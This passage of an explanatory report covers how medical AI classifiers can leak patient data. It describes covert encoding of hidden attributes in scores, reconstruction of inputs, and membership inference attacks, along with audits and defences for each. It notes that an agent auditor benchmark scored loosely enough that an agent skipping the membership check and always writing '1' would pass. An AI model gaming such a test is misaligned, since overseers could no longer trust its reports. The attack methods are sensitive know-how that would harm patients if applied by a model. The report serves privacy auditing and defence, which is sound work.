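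The same trick works with many classes, as long as the hidden attribute has no more possible values than the classifier has classes. The provider puts 0.8 on the diagnosed class and 0.2 on a class whose position in the list encodes the hidden value. A result of 0.8 for one tumour subclass and 0.2 for another would look like an ordinary split from the Heidelberg classifier, whose 184 subclasses could encode an attribute with up to 184 values.

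A single-output model that only ever returned 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1 would soon look odd, so Malekzadeh and colleagues also tried a subtler method. They trained a network to give confident scores to people without the hidden attribute and less confident scores to people with it. Scores of 0.95 and 0.75 for the same class lead to the same label, but their entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, is 0.29 for the first and 0.81 for the second. The provider compares the entropy with a threshold to infer the attribute. Another method trains the classifier together with a small decoder network, and the two learn a code that no person designed.

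The researchers tested these methods on photographs of faces. An ordinary smile detector was about 92% accurate, and the person's sex could be inferred from its scores with 68% accuracy, about the same as always guessing the more common sex. A version trained to secretly encode sex in its scores still detected smiles with 91.6% accuracy, but sex could now be inferred with 96% accuracy. In another test, they trained a classifier for sex to also encode whether the person was white. They measured both by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC for sex fell from 0.97 to 0.94, while the AUC for race rose from about 0.5 to 0.89.

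Ordinary classifiers with only two classes revealed little more than population statistics would. More classes may reveal somewhat more. The outputs of an ordinary classifier with two age groups revealed whether a person was white 62% of the time, and those of one with five age groups did so 67% of the time. Always guessing "not white" would be right about 58% of the time. Age and race may be correlated in those photographs, which would explain part of the gap. The result also applies only to attributes outside the classifier's task. An ordinary classifier's two astrocytoma scores do reveal malignancy, because its classes are low-grade and high-grade tumours.

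The evidence comes from two sets of face images, where sex and race are easy for a network to detect. Hiding an attribute that was harder to detect worked less well. Networks trained only to detect wavy hair were right 77% of the time, and when networks hid this attribute in a smile detector's scores, it could be recovered with at most about the same accuracy. Malekzadeh and colleagues did not test medical models or look for hidden signals in products already on sale.

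A provider that receives the scan itself doesn't need a code hidden in the scores, since it can run a second classifier on the scan. A hidden code matters when the provider sees the scores but not the scan, for example because the hospital runs the model on its own computers, or sends the scan encrypted, and returns the scores for billing or quality monitoring. Hospitals choose these arrangements to protect patients, and a hidden code would defeat part of that protection.

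The hidden code can also spread to other models. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate a smile detector whose scores secretly encoded each person's sex. They used only unlabelled photographs and the detector's scores, yet sex could be correctly inferred from the smaller network's scores 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the original. A hospital that trains its own small model to imitate a provider's scores could copy a hidden signal without knowing it.

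### Rebuilding the input from the scores

A provider that can hide one attribute in a model's output might try to hide the whole scan there. In *Vicious Classifiers*, Malekzadeh and Gündüz (2022) trained a classifier together with a second network that reconstructs the input image from the classifier's scores. The training objective is a weighted sum of the errors on the stated task, such as diagnosis, and the errors in the reconstructed image. The provider chooses the weights.

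They tried this on six standard image collections, none of them medical: one each of handwritten digits, clothing and celebrity faces, and three of everyday objects. Success depended largely on how many numbers the classifier returned. With 40 yes/no attributes for a face, the similarity between the redrawn and original photographs reached 0.84 on a scale where 1 means identical, while accuracy on the attributes fell from 88.4% to 86.4%. With only ten outputs for photographs of objects, similarity was about 0.4. The first few outputs helped most. Going from one face attribute to five raised similarity by about 0.14, while going from five to ten added only 0.05.

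A redrawn face can look convincing simply because faces are alike, which is the imputation objection again. To account for this, Malekzadeh and Gündüz divide each original image's distance from the average image by its distance from the redrawn one, then average this ratio over all the test images. A value of 1 means the redrawn image is no closer to the original than the average image is. The value was about 1.29 for faces and 1.39 for digits, but only 1.01 for photographs of objects when the model had ten outputs. By this measure, the scores in that last case revealed almost nothing beyond a generic picture.

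Raw scores also gave better reconstructions than probabilities that add up to 1, because converting the scores to probabilities loses some information. That loss doesn't protect patients when the model is multi-label, because it converts each finding's score separately and anyone can undo the conversion by taking the logit. A chest X-ray model with 14 separate findings is therefore more exposed than you might expect from its scores between 0 and 1.

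These were small images, and a chest X-ray has far more detail. A methylation file has values for hundreds of thousands of positions, so 184 scores could at best rebuild a coarse version of it. That might still be enough to tell which of a few candidates the file came from. These six collections don't settle the question for medical data.

### How much there is to hide in medical data

*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether tissue slides reveal demographic information about patients, using 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients in one New York health system. A general pathology model turned each small tile of a slide into 384 numbers. The researchers then trained new classifiers on those numbers to predict sex, age group and self-reported race, separately for each of 25 organs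 where the question made sense.

The mean AUC across organs was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in stomach tissue but 0.59 in the pancreas, and the AUC for race ranged from 0.79 in skin to 0.53 in the pancreas.

Differences in disease could explain these figures. Patients aged 20 to 34, for example, made up 30% of the breast samples with a common benign lump but 10% of breast samples overall, so a classifier that recognised the lump could use it to help predict age. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the AUC only among patients with similar diagnoses. The AUC fell by about 0.02 for age group and 0.01 for sex and race, so diagnosis does not explain most of the signal.

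The study also tested a stricter training method that balanced the demographic groups within each type of diagnosis. Mean AUCs dropped to 0.70, 0.65 and 0.59, but the same method without the restriction on diagnosis scored at most 0.02 higher, so most of the drop came from the method rather than the restriction. The remaining signal could come from the tissue or from how patients reach a biopsy. For example, doctors may biopsy psoriasis more often in some groups than in others. All the slides came from one health system, and the study did not locate the features responsible.

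Chen and colleagues used the pathology model's internal numbers rather than the scores that a diagnostic product returns. A single case could contribute up to 100,000 tiles, or about 38 million numbers, while a diagnostic report has a few hundred at most. The study is therefore good evidence that slides contain demographic information a dishonest provider could encode, but very weak evidence that ordinary reports reveal it. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work closer to the running example, in which a model that had learned to detect IDH1 mutations in gliomas from slides retained information about the patient's race.

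Some of these inferences are harmless under the subtraction test. A request form usually gives the patient's age and sex, so a provider learns nothing new by inferring them. Race, smoking, a second illness or an inherited variant may not be on the form, so those are the attributes worth testing for.

### Checks on a supplied model

A hospital can run the subtraction test itself. It needs a few hundred past cases for which it has the diagnosis and the attributes in question, and it runs them through the supplied model. On half of the cases, an analyst trains three simple predictors of an attribute such as smoking: one that uses the background alone, one that adds the diagnosis and one that adds the scores. The analyst then tests each predictor on the other half. If the third clearly outperforms the second, the scores contain information about the attribute that the diagnosis does not.

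The test can detect smaller signals when it has more cases. With 200 smokers and 200 non-smokers in the checking half, a predictor with no real signal would reach an AUC above 0.56 only about one time in 40. With 20 of each, that threshold rises to 0.68, but the test could still detect a signal as strong as the 0.89 for race in the face experiment. A hospital that tests 20 unrelated attributes at this level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should repeat any positive finding on new cases before accusing anyone.

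A check that takes less work is to compare the scores of different groups of patients with the same diagnosis. If a classifier is right equally often for men and women but typically gives men 0.95 and women 0.75, its scores match the observed frequencies for at most one of the two groups. The confident-or-hesitant trick leaves this pattern, but so can innocent causes such as poorer images from one group, so the pattern is a reason to ask the provider questions. This check is also easier to evade. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict age group while hiding race in its scores, and added a penalty for hesitant scores. Its scores were less hesitant than an ordinary classifier's (an average entropy of 0.33 bits against 0.48), yet race could still be inferred correctly from them 70% of the time, compared with 58% for the ordinary classifier.

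Malekzadeh and Gündüz suggest checking how well the model fits its stated task. A model trained only to diagnose should come close to the best possible solution for diagnosis, and a second purpose moves it away from that solution. This hardly affects accuracy, but it can show up in the usual training error, −ln(score for the correct class). Scores of 0.95 and 0.75 for the correct class both give the right label, but their errors are 0.05 and 0.29. The check needs only a small set of labelled cases and no access to the model's internals. However, it takes several rounds of training and a threshold for raising the alarm, so most hospital laboratories would need outside help to do it.

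A hospital that has the model file can prune the network, deleting its least important connections, but this does not reliably remove a hidden signal. When Malekzadeh and colleagues deleted up to half of the connections, performance on the stated task barely changed, while the hidden signal faded in some versions and stayed strong in others. If the recipient does not need the scores, sending only the label leaves much less room for a hidden signal.

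None of these checks can rule out a hidden signal completely. The hospital has to guess which attribute the provider might have hidden, and it can test only for attributes that it has on record. A provider could also hide the attribute in the third decimal place of a few small scores, where a simple predictor trained on a few hundred cases would probably miss it. Malekzadeh and colleagues note that the best data for such tests usually belong to the providers, and suggest that regulators test models, using controlled access and cases labelled for sensitive attributes. A regulator could pool cases from many hospitals, which would make weak signals easier to find. Whoever runs the tests has to repeat them for each new version, because a clean result for one version is no evidence about the next.

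## Testing whether results give away the patients in the training data

Membership inference means judging from a model's scores whether someone's record was in its training data. It threatens the training patients rather than the patient being tested. How much harm it does depends on what the training patients had in common.

### When membership is a diagnosis

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy, a treatment that helps the immune system attack tumours. All its training patients had cancer. Blood counts often give no clear sign of cancer, so an insurer could have somebody's counts without knowing about the illness. If the insurer could show that those counts were in the training data, it would learn that the person had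 cancer.

Membership in the training data of other models reveals much less. Ben Glocker, one of Knolle's co-authors, told Ntumba, a writer for Imperial College London, that membership may reveal little if the training patients came from a broad population, but can directly reveal sensitive medical information if they all had one disease or attended one hospital. Knolle made the same point in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*: "The more specific the training cohort is, the larger the privacy risk."

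It may also be easier to tell who was in the training data when the data covers a narrow group of patients. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested models trained on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The leaks were largest for datasets that were small or came from a single institution, and much smaller for large, varied datasets. The researchers point out that knowing a person's data was used in training can also show which hospital the person attended or which study they joined.

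### How the test works

Training adjusts a model to fit its training records, so it is usually slightly more confident about those records than it would have been without them. Early tests therefore used a single confidence cutoff for all patients and counted any record that scored above, say, 0.99 as a member of the training set.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that a separate cutoff for each record works much better than one cutoff for all records, because some records are easier to classify than others. Almost any chest X-ray model might give a textbook case of pneumonia a score of 0.99, whether or not it trained on that image. An unusual case might get 0.7 from models that didn't train on it and 0.95 from models that did. A score of 0.95 would then be good evidence that the model trained on the unusual case, but a textbook case could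 score that high either way.

The likelihood-ratio test, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, sets the standard for each record separately:

1. The tester gathers data similar to the model's training data and trains a set of reference models, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. The tester submits the record to every reference model, notes the score for the record's correct class and converts it to a logit.
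3. The tester fits one bell curve to the logits from models trained with the record and another to the logits from models trained without it.
4. The tester submits the record to the real model and compares the heights of the two curves at the logit it returns. The ratio of the heights is the likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule turns into a probability of membership.

The conversion to logits matters because raw scores don't follow a bell curve.

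Suppose the logits for one record average 3.0 from models trained with it and 1.0 from models trained without it, and each group follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. These averages correspond to scores of about 0.95 and 0.73. If the real model returns a logit of 2.8, the curve for models trained with the record is about 12 times as high at that point as the curve for models trained without it. If a tester initially thought there was a 10% chance that the person was in the training data, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 12 to 9, a probability of just under 60%.

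Training a hundred or more reference models for one person takes a lot of computation. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes a less demanding "offline" version that needs only models trained without the record, so a tester can train them once and use them for any number of people. A newer variant, the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), needs only one or two reference models. It compensates by comparing the record's score with the scores of other, similar records.

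### Measuring how exposed one record is

An attacker wants a verdict about one model. Someone who audits a training procedure needs to know how exposed each record would be across the many models that the procedure could produce. Knolle and colleagues measure this with an AUC for each record:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}}\right)$$

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits from models trained with the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for models trained without it, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The AUC is the probability that a model trained with the record scores it higher than a model trained without it.

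For the record above, the difference between the means is 2.0 and the square root is 1.13. Dividing them gives 1.77, and Φ(1.77) is 0.96, so the record is highly exposed. A second record has the same standard deviations but means of 1.2 and 1.1. The difference is 0.1, which gives 0.09 after division, and Φ(0.09) is 0.54, barely better than guessing.

The margin of error of these estimates depends on the number of models. With 100 models trained with each record and 100 without it, the 95% interval is about 0.93 to 0.99 for the first record and 0.46 to 0.62 for the second. The second record may therefore not be exposed at all.

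An attacker sees one score from one model and has to choose a cutoff, so an AUC of 0.96 doesn't mean the attacker will be right 96% of the time. For the first record, a cutoff halfway between the two means gives the right answer 89% of the time. A cautious attacker could choose a cutoff that only one in 1,000 models trained without the record would exceed, which would make false accusations rare but detect a real member only 28% of the time.

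### An audit of seven medical datasets

Knolle and colleagues applied this measure to seven real patient datasets. The last column of the table gives the standard model's diagnostic performance on each dataset.

| Data | Records | Patients | What the models predicted | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 224,313 | 64,539 | 14 findings | 0.89 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 377,110 | 65,379 | 14 findings | 0.85 |
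| Fitzpatrick 17k (skin photographs) | 16,523 | Unknown | No tumour, benign or malignant | 0.87 |
| FairVision (images of the retina) | 28,542 | 28,542 | Seven classes of eye health | 0.82 |
| EMBED (mammograms) | 360,159 | 19,429 | Breast density | 0.94 |
| PTB-XL (ECGs) | 21,799 | 18,869 | Five groups of heart findings | 0.92 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (emergency records) | 418,007 | 201,213 | Admission to hospital | 0.82 |

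For each collection, the researchers trained 200 neural networks of about 1.5 million parameters, each on a random half of the patients, so each patient was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the rest. They split the data by patient because many people have several similar images. If they had split it by image, a model trained without one of a woman's mammograms would often have been trained on another almost like it, and the difference in scores would have shrunk. Their first experiments did split the data by record, and they underestimated the exposure of patients with several similar images.

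Recognising a single record is enough to identify a patient as a member of the training data, so the researchers gave each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records. They also took steps against overfitting, where a model memorises its training data instead of learning general patterns, such as keeping the version of each model that performed best on unseen data. The models' diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results.

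In all seven collections, the attack did little better than guessing on average, yet it could identify a small group of patients almost every time. An average can hide such a group. If 10 patients in 10,000 have an AUC of 1.0 and everyone else has 0.5, the mean is 0.5005. Many researchers try to avoid this problem by reporting how many members an attack catches at a very low false-positive rate, such as one in 10,000. Knolle and colleagues found that this figure also hides the most exposed patients when the auditor calculates it across all records.

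Larger models and larger images exposed more patients. With the skin photographs, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more in the smallest network. The share was 1 in 10,000 in a larger network of the same type and 1 in 1,000 in a vision transformer, a larger network of a different type. It rose to 1 in 10 when the transformer was given images of 128 × 128 pixels instead of 64 × 64. Diagnostic performance also improved greatly. Knolle and colleagues attribute both changes to the many unusual cases in medical data. A model can do its best on rare cases only by fitting the few examples it has very closely, which makes those patients easy to recognise. They conclude that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases.

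The 1 in 10 figure should not be applied to other medical models. The skin collection has no patient identifiers, so the researchers counted every image as a separate patient. They also trained the larger networks with settings they had chosen for the original models, which may have increased memorisation. The biggest jump came from using larger images with the same network. The trend was similar but weaker in the CheXpert chest X-rays, where the transformers also diagnosed less well than the smaller networks.

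### Which patients were most exposed

To compare groups of patients, Knolle and colleagues checked whose records made up the 1% with the highest AUCs in four of the collections. In the emergency records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common in the top 1% than in the data as a whole. Black patients were over-represented by 31% and patients with a cancer diagnosis by 18%.

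The differences were much larger for mammograms. Images that radiologists had marked as suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole collection, and images of extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common. The models were trained only to predict breast density and never received the tumour findings. A developer who checked only the training labels would not expect women with suspicious mammograms to be among the most exposed.

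Group size explains part of this. Most of the over-represented groups supplied less than 20% of a collection's records, though the correlation between size and exposure was only weak to moderate. The top 1% is also a relative cutoff, so a record can be among the most exposed in its collection and still have a modest AUC.

These results suggest testing the rare subclasses first in the Heidelberg brain tumour classifier. Its 7,495 training profiles cover 184 subclasses, an average of about 41 each, and the rare subclasses have fewer. Knolle and colleagues tested only neural networks, whereas the Heidelberg classifier is a random forest. But each tree in a random forest is typically trained on a sample of the profiles, and trees trained on a profile tend to vote for its correct class. A leak is therefore plausible, and patients with the rarest tumours would probably be the most exposed.

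### An attack on two published models

The 200-model audit requires the training data, which an outsider doesn't have. Knolle and colleagues therefore also attacked two chest X-ray models from a public software library, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They used RMIA with a single reference model from the same library, trained on a third collection of X-rays. The attack required no model training and can run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

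The test of each model used 25,000 images from its own collection and 25,000 from the other. The attack ranked a member above a non-member 61 times in 100 for the CheXpert model (AUC 0.61) and 65 times in 100 for the MIMIC-CXR model (AUC 0.65). This is better than chance but far too weak to establish whether a particular person was in the data.

Part of the signal may come from the hospital, because members and non-members came from different institutions. A model that was more confident about all images from its own hospital would produce the same result, even for patients it had never seen. Swapping which collection supplied the members rules out the possibility that one hospital's images are simply easier for any model, since that would push one of the two AUCs below 0.5. Knolle and colleagues note that a real attacker would face the same mixture of sources. Wang and colleagues also drew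 their non-members from other datasets, and argue that revealing a person's institution is itself a privacy risk. That may be true, but revealing the institution doesn't prove that a named patient was in the training data.

### What an attacker must already know

Membership inference requires the attacker to already hold the patient's record, which limits who could attempt it. The attacker could be staff at another hospital, an insurer, a laboratory or someone with a stolen file. In many cases the record itself shows the illness, so learning that the patient was in the training data adds little. The immunotherapy model is an exception because its inputs are too ordinary to reveal the illness.

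The standard test also needs the correct label, because it uses the model's score for the correct class. In the immunotherapy case, the label would be how the patient fared on the treatment, and anyone who knew that would already know the patient had cancer. An attacker with only the blood counts would have to try each possible label, which should make the test less accurate. Membership in the training data could reveal that a patient had cancer, but the attack might not succeed.

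An attacker may not need the whole record, though. Knolle and colleagues repeated the test on the emergency records with only 20 of the 64 items, including age, sex, main complaints, temperature and blood pressure. They also tested the ECG models with only one of the usual 12 leads, which are different electrical views of the heart. The attacks were generally less successful, but AUCs were still high for some patients.

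### Are these attacks a real threat?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership*, argue that researchers overrate the danger. They set five conditions for a real threat. Membership in the training data must reveal something new and sensitive. The model must not be badly overfitted, which they define as a gap of more than 10 percentage points between accuracy on training data and on new data. The model's accuracy must be within 5% of the best available, since nobody would deploy a much worse model. The attack must be reliable and within an attacker's resources.

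They applied these conditions to 13 well-known attacks, which other researchers had tested in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 37 combinations had enough information to judge overfitting, and 27 of those used overfitted models. Of the 50 with known accuracy, 38 used models that were not competitive. Eight of the 13 attacks required too many resources by their standard. No attack met all the conditions.

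Their standard for reliability corrects a real weakness in this research. Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, but in practice most candidates were never in the training data. If p is the share of candidates who were, the share of an attacker's accusations that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

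where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of members the attack catches and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-members it wrongly accuses. One experiment on shopping records caught 4.1% of members and accused 0.1% of non-members. With equal numbers of each, 98% of its accusations were correct. If only 10% of candidates were members, 82% would be. Jebreel and colleagues require at least 95% in that situation, and 16 of the 61 combinations met the requirement.

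A highly exposed record can pass this standard. For the record with an AUC of 0.96, the cautious attacker identifies 28% of members and wrongly accuses 0.1% of non-members. If 10% of candidates were members, about 97% of accusations would be correct, and if only 1% were, about 74% would be. The attack works best when other information has already narrowed the candidates, for example if the attacker knows the person attended the hospital that supplied the data.

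Jebreel and colleagues also describe a "membership paradox". If the training data cover only part of a population, a person can plausibly deny being in them, because somebody else might share the details that the attacker knows. If the data cover everybody, membership is no secret. This argument is strong when the attacker knows only a few details, such as age and postcode, and wants to deduce another fact from the training records. It is weaker when the attacker holds a complete scan, which almost certainly belongs to one person, and when everyone in the training data has the same disease, because membership alone then reveals the diagnosis. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing membership in a sensitive group can violate privacy.

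The review also predates Knolle and colleagues' audit. The experiments it covers mostly used everyday images, text and consumer records, though three of its datasets concern health. It evaluates each attack over a whole dataset, so it could not detect the small groups of highly exposed patients that the audit found. Its objection to the resources attacks require is also weaker now, because the attack on the published X-ray models used a ready-made reference model.

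Another of its objections does apply to the audit. Models trained on half the available data tend to overfit more than models trained on all of it, so Knolle and colleagues may have overstated the exposure that a finished product would cause. But they may also have understated it, because most of their images were only 64 × 64 pixels, and in the skin data larger images greatly increased exposure. Nobody has measured the net effect of these two biases.

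*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also shows that the likelihood-ratio test flags different records as members when researchers repeat the training. An AUC averaged over 200 models therefore describes how exposed a patient is on average when developers train this kind of model, but the patient may be more or less exposed in the one model that a provider releases. The likelihood ratios are still useful for ranking patients by risk.

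### Whether encoded race or sex makes a patient easier to find

Like tissue slides, chest X-rays carry information about patients' sex, age and race. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) found that the patients whose characteristics a model encoded most clearly were not the easiest to recognise as members of its training data.

They used three ready-made networks that turn a chest X-ray into several hundred numbers. They then trained small classifiers to detect disease from those numbers. As in Knolle and colleagues' audit, they trained 200 classifiers for each set-up, each on a random half of the patients. For each patient, they measured how clearly the numbers reflected sex, age group and race, and compared this with the patient's membership AUC.

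In the CheXpert data, the correlations in all 72 comparisons were close enough to zero to rule out any stronger than 0.1 in either direction. This is better evidence than a non-significant result, which could mean only that the study was too small. In a second X-ray collection, 22 of 28 comparisons met the same standard. The other six concerned age, and in those, patients whose age was easier to detect were slightly less exposed. Removing most of the easily readable demographic information from the numbers left exposure almost unchanged.

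The size of the classifier and the length of training mattered far more. With one of the three networks, the simplest type of classifier had an average attack AUC of 0.69, and 1.4% of patients had an AUC of at least 0.9. A larger classifier trained for 30 rounds had an average attack AUC of 0.91, and 60% of patients had an AUC of at least 0.9. Its diagnostic performance was no better than the simplest classifier's (0.766 against 0.772). When the larger classifier was trained for only five rounds, its average attack AUC was also 0.69.

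This qualifies Knolle and colleagues' conclusion that a trade-off is inevitable. Fitting rare cases closely may improve a model, but the long training here exposed most of the patients without improving the model. The figures may not carry over to a model trained from scratch, because the classifiers were small and built on fixed networks, and developers had already trained the network in this example on CheXpert images.

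The study doesn't contradict the figures for Medicaid and Black patients. Those figures describe how often members of a group are among the most exposed, and Knolle and colleagues attribute the differences between groups partly to group size. Askari and Golnari accounted for group size and asked whether the encoding itself added risk. They found that patients with many findings, rare findings or images unlike anyone else's were more exposed. But these features left most of the differences between patients unexplained, so a developer cannot identify the exposed patients from the records alone and has to run the test.

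### AI agents as auditors

Few hospitals have staff who could program such a test. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) examined whether AI agents could do the work. Each agent received a trained clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions. It had to write and run the code for four checks, covering membership inference, calibration and two kinds of deliberate tampering with the model's inputs, and then combine the results into a security score out of 100.

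The task had six versions, using a breast cancer dataset and intensive care records, and each agent tried every version three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 runs. GPT-4o succeeded in 11. In five of its failures it stopped without submitting a report, in one it submitted an empty file, and in another it combined four correct results into a score of 34.8 instead of 56.8. All 54 runs cost about $47, and Claude took roughly 25 minutes to complete the six versions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from 2024 and 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

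The study is good evidence that agents can carry out a written audit plan cheaply, but it gives little evidence on whether they can find exposed patients. The instructions set out each method step by step, and all the models were small, simple classifiers. The membership check used only four reference models and measured average accuracy over at most 200 members and 200 non-members. The same kind of average hid the exposed patients in Knolle and colleagues' audit.

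The scoring was also too loose to test the membership check. The correct value for this check was between 0.965 and 1 in all six versions, where 1 means that the attacker does no better than guessing. Eniolade accepted any answer within 0.1 of the correct value, so an agent that skipped the check and always wrote "1" would have passed. A better trial would include models with known leaks and require the agent to name the exposed patients.

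### Running an audit and reporting it

The developer or provider has to run the full audit, because it requires the training data and the training software. In a statement from the Technical University of Munich (2026), Knolle and his colleagues call for developers to assess the risk to individual patients before they release a model. Computing time should rarely be an obstacle, since the researchers estimate that all their experiments would take about 900 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. An audit that follows their method has these steps:

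1. Write down what all the training patients have in common, such as a disease, a hospital or a study. This is what membership would reveal.
2. Draw 200 random halves of the patients so that every patient is in exactly 100 of them, and keep all of a patient's records together.
3. Train a model on each half with the same network, settings and image size as the product.
4. Submit every record to all 200 models and save the logit of the score for its correct class. For a multi-label model, Knolle and colleagues rescale the raw outputs so that they add up to 1, then use the total for all the conditions the patient has.
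5. Calculate each record's AUC and its margin of error.
6. Assign the membership labels at random and repeat the calculation, to see what AUCs chance alone produces.
7. Combine the records of each patient, and report the number of patients at each level of exposure.

Step 6 gives a baseline for the other steps. When Askari and Golnari did this, 1% of patients still had an AUC above about 0.61, although the test was set up so that nobody was exposed. Using each patient's highest AUC makes high values by luck more likely, because a patient with 20 images has 20 chances of getting one. In their study, the number of images seemed to be a major cause of exposure, but most of that effect disappeared when they used the average AUC or one randomly chosen image instead of the highest AUC. A report should therefore give both the highest and the average AUC for each patient.

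A small dataset allows a more precise audit. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) used 4,000 random halves of 1,014 maternal health records, so each record was in 2,000 of them. The margin of error is less than a quarter of what it would be with 200 models. For each record, the paper reported the lower end of the 95% interval, with a floor of 0.5. This is a sensible way to decide which patients to count as exposed, because a high lower end is unlikely to arise by chance. The upper end is more useful for deciding which patients are safe, since even that value must be low.

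The main result should be the number of patients exposed. An invented example might read: "Of 12,000 patients, 40 had an AUC of at least 0.9 and six had at least 0.95; the average was 0.52." A reader who saw only the average would think nobody was at risk. The report should also break down the exposed patients by diagnosis, hospital and demographic group, and give the actual numbers, because a large percentage increase may refer to very few people. Jebreel and colleagues would add the model's accuracy on training data and on new data, the variation between runs, the resources the attack requires and its precision at a realistic share of members. These figures let a hospital judge both whether the model leaks patient information and whether an attack is practical.

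A new version of the model needs a new audit, because its training data and settings have changed. Between audits, a provider can calculate the ratio of the model's average error on new data to its average error on the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that this ratio closely tracks the success of the attack and takes almost no extra computing. But the ratio is based on averages, so a low ratio doesn't show that every patient is safe.

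A hospital that buys a model can't repeat the audit, but it may be able to run a smaller check if it contributed records to the training data. It can run the records it sent and similar ones it kept back through the model, then compare the scores. Both sets come from the same hospital, which avoids the main weakness of the test on the published X-ray models. With only one model to query, the hospital can detect a general leak but can't measure each patient's exposure, so it still needs the provider's per-patient figures.

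## Limiting what the results reveal about training patients

Developers can hide part of a model's output, train a second model on the first one's outputs, or limit how much any single record affects the model during training. Hiding output takes little programming, a second model needs a second set of data, and training with a mathematical guarantee on each record's influence can reduce diagnostic accuracy.

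### Returning less

Rounding the scores is the simplest defence against membership inference, which relies on small differences between the scores of training records and other records. But for the two example records from the audit, rounding to one decimal place hides the difference only for the second, which was barely exposed (AUC 0.54). The first record, which needed protection, scored about 0.95 in models trained with it and 0.73 in models trained without it, and these round to 1.0 and 0.7. The second record's average logits of 1.2 and 1.1 correspond to scores of 0.77 and 0.75, which both round to 0.8.

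Scores vary from one model to the next, so averages don't fully show the effect of rounding. With the same bell curves as before, rounding lowers the first record's AUC only from 0.96 to 0.94. Rounding does more to hinder an attacker who wants few false positives. With exact scores, such an attacker could identify 28% of members while wrongly flagging one non-member in 1,000. With rounded scores, the strictest rule is to flag only records that score 1.0, which identifies 53% of members but wrongly flags about one non-member in 130. If 1% of candidates were members, 41% of the flagged records would be members, compared with 74% for exact scores. An attacker could recover some of the lost detail by submitting several slightly altered copies of the record and averaging the scores.

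Rounding also affects the diagnosis. A score of 0.86 rounds to 0.9 and would wrongly pass the Heidelberg threshold, so the provider has to apply the threshold before rounding. If four related subclasses score 0.5, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14, their total of 0.92 passes as a family, but their rounded scores add up to 0.8. The malignancy coefficient for astrocytoma stops working, because 0.04 and 0.0004 both become 0.0. Losing the coefficient protects the tested patient from a curious outsider, but also withholds it from a doctor who wants it.

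Returning only the top class and its score does almost nothing to protect training patients. The standard attack uses the score for the correct class, which is the top score whenever the classifier is right. Hiding the other 183 scores mainly protects the tested patient.

### Returning only the label

An attacker who sees only a label has one crude rule: guess that the record was in the training data if the label is right, and that it wasn't if the label is wrong. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the share of correct guesses is

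$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\text{accuracy on training data}-\text{accuracy on new data}}{2}$$

The Heidelberg classifier's top subclass was right for 95% of profiles in cross-validation. Someone could try to tell whether a profile was used in training by guessing yes if the top subclass is right and no if it is wrong. Even if the classifier were right for every training profile, this rule would succeed only 52.5% of the time on an equal mix of training and new profiles.

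Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, found much better rules for inferring whether a record was in the training data. The attacker submits altered copies of the record and sees how much alteration it takes to change the label. Training records tend to withstand more alteration than other records. In a simple linear model, the distance from a record to the point where its label flips is the logit divided by a constant, so an attacker who can measure the distance has in effect recovered the score.

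Researchers measured a record's distance from the model's decision boundary in several ways. One was to rotate or shift an image slightly, and another was to add random noise and count how often the label stayed the same. The most precise method started from an input with a different label and moved it step by step towards the target record, keeping it just across the boundary from the record.

On records of Texas hospital stays, an attack that used the scores was right 84.0% of the time, and the noise method, which used only labels, was right 80.3% of the time. On a collection of everyday photographs, the boundary search was right 88.0% of the time and the score-based attack 88.1%. These models were badly overfitted, though. The crude rule alone reached 73.9% on the hospital records, which implies that the model was 48 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data.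 The experiments are good evidence that hiding the scores does little to close a leak that already exists, but they don't show that a well-trained diagnostic model leaks this much.

The same objection applies to defences that return disguised scores. MemGuard, for example, alters the scores but keeps the label the same. It reduced the score-based attack on the hospital records to 50%, no better than guessing, but the label-only attack still reached 80.3%. Disguised scores are also no longer calibrated, which is a drawback in medicine.

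### Limiting queries

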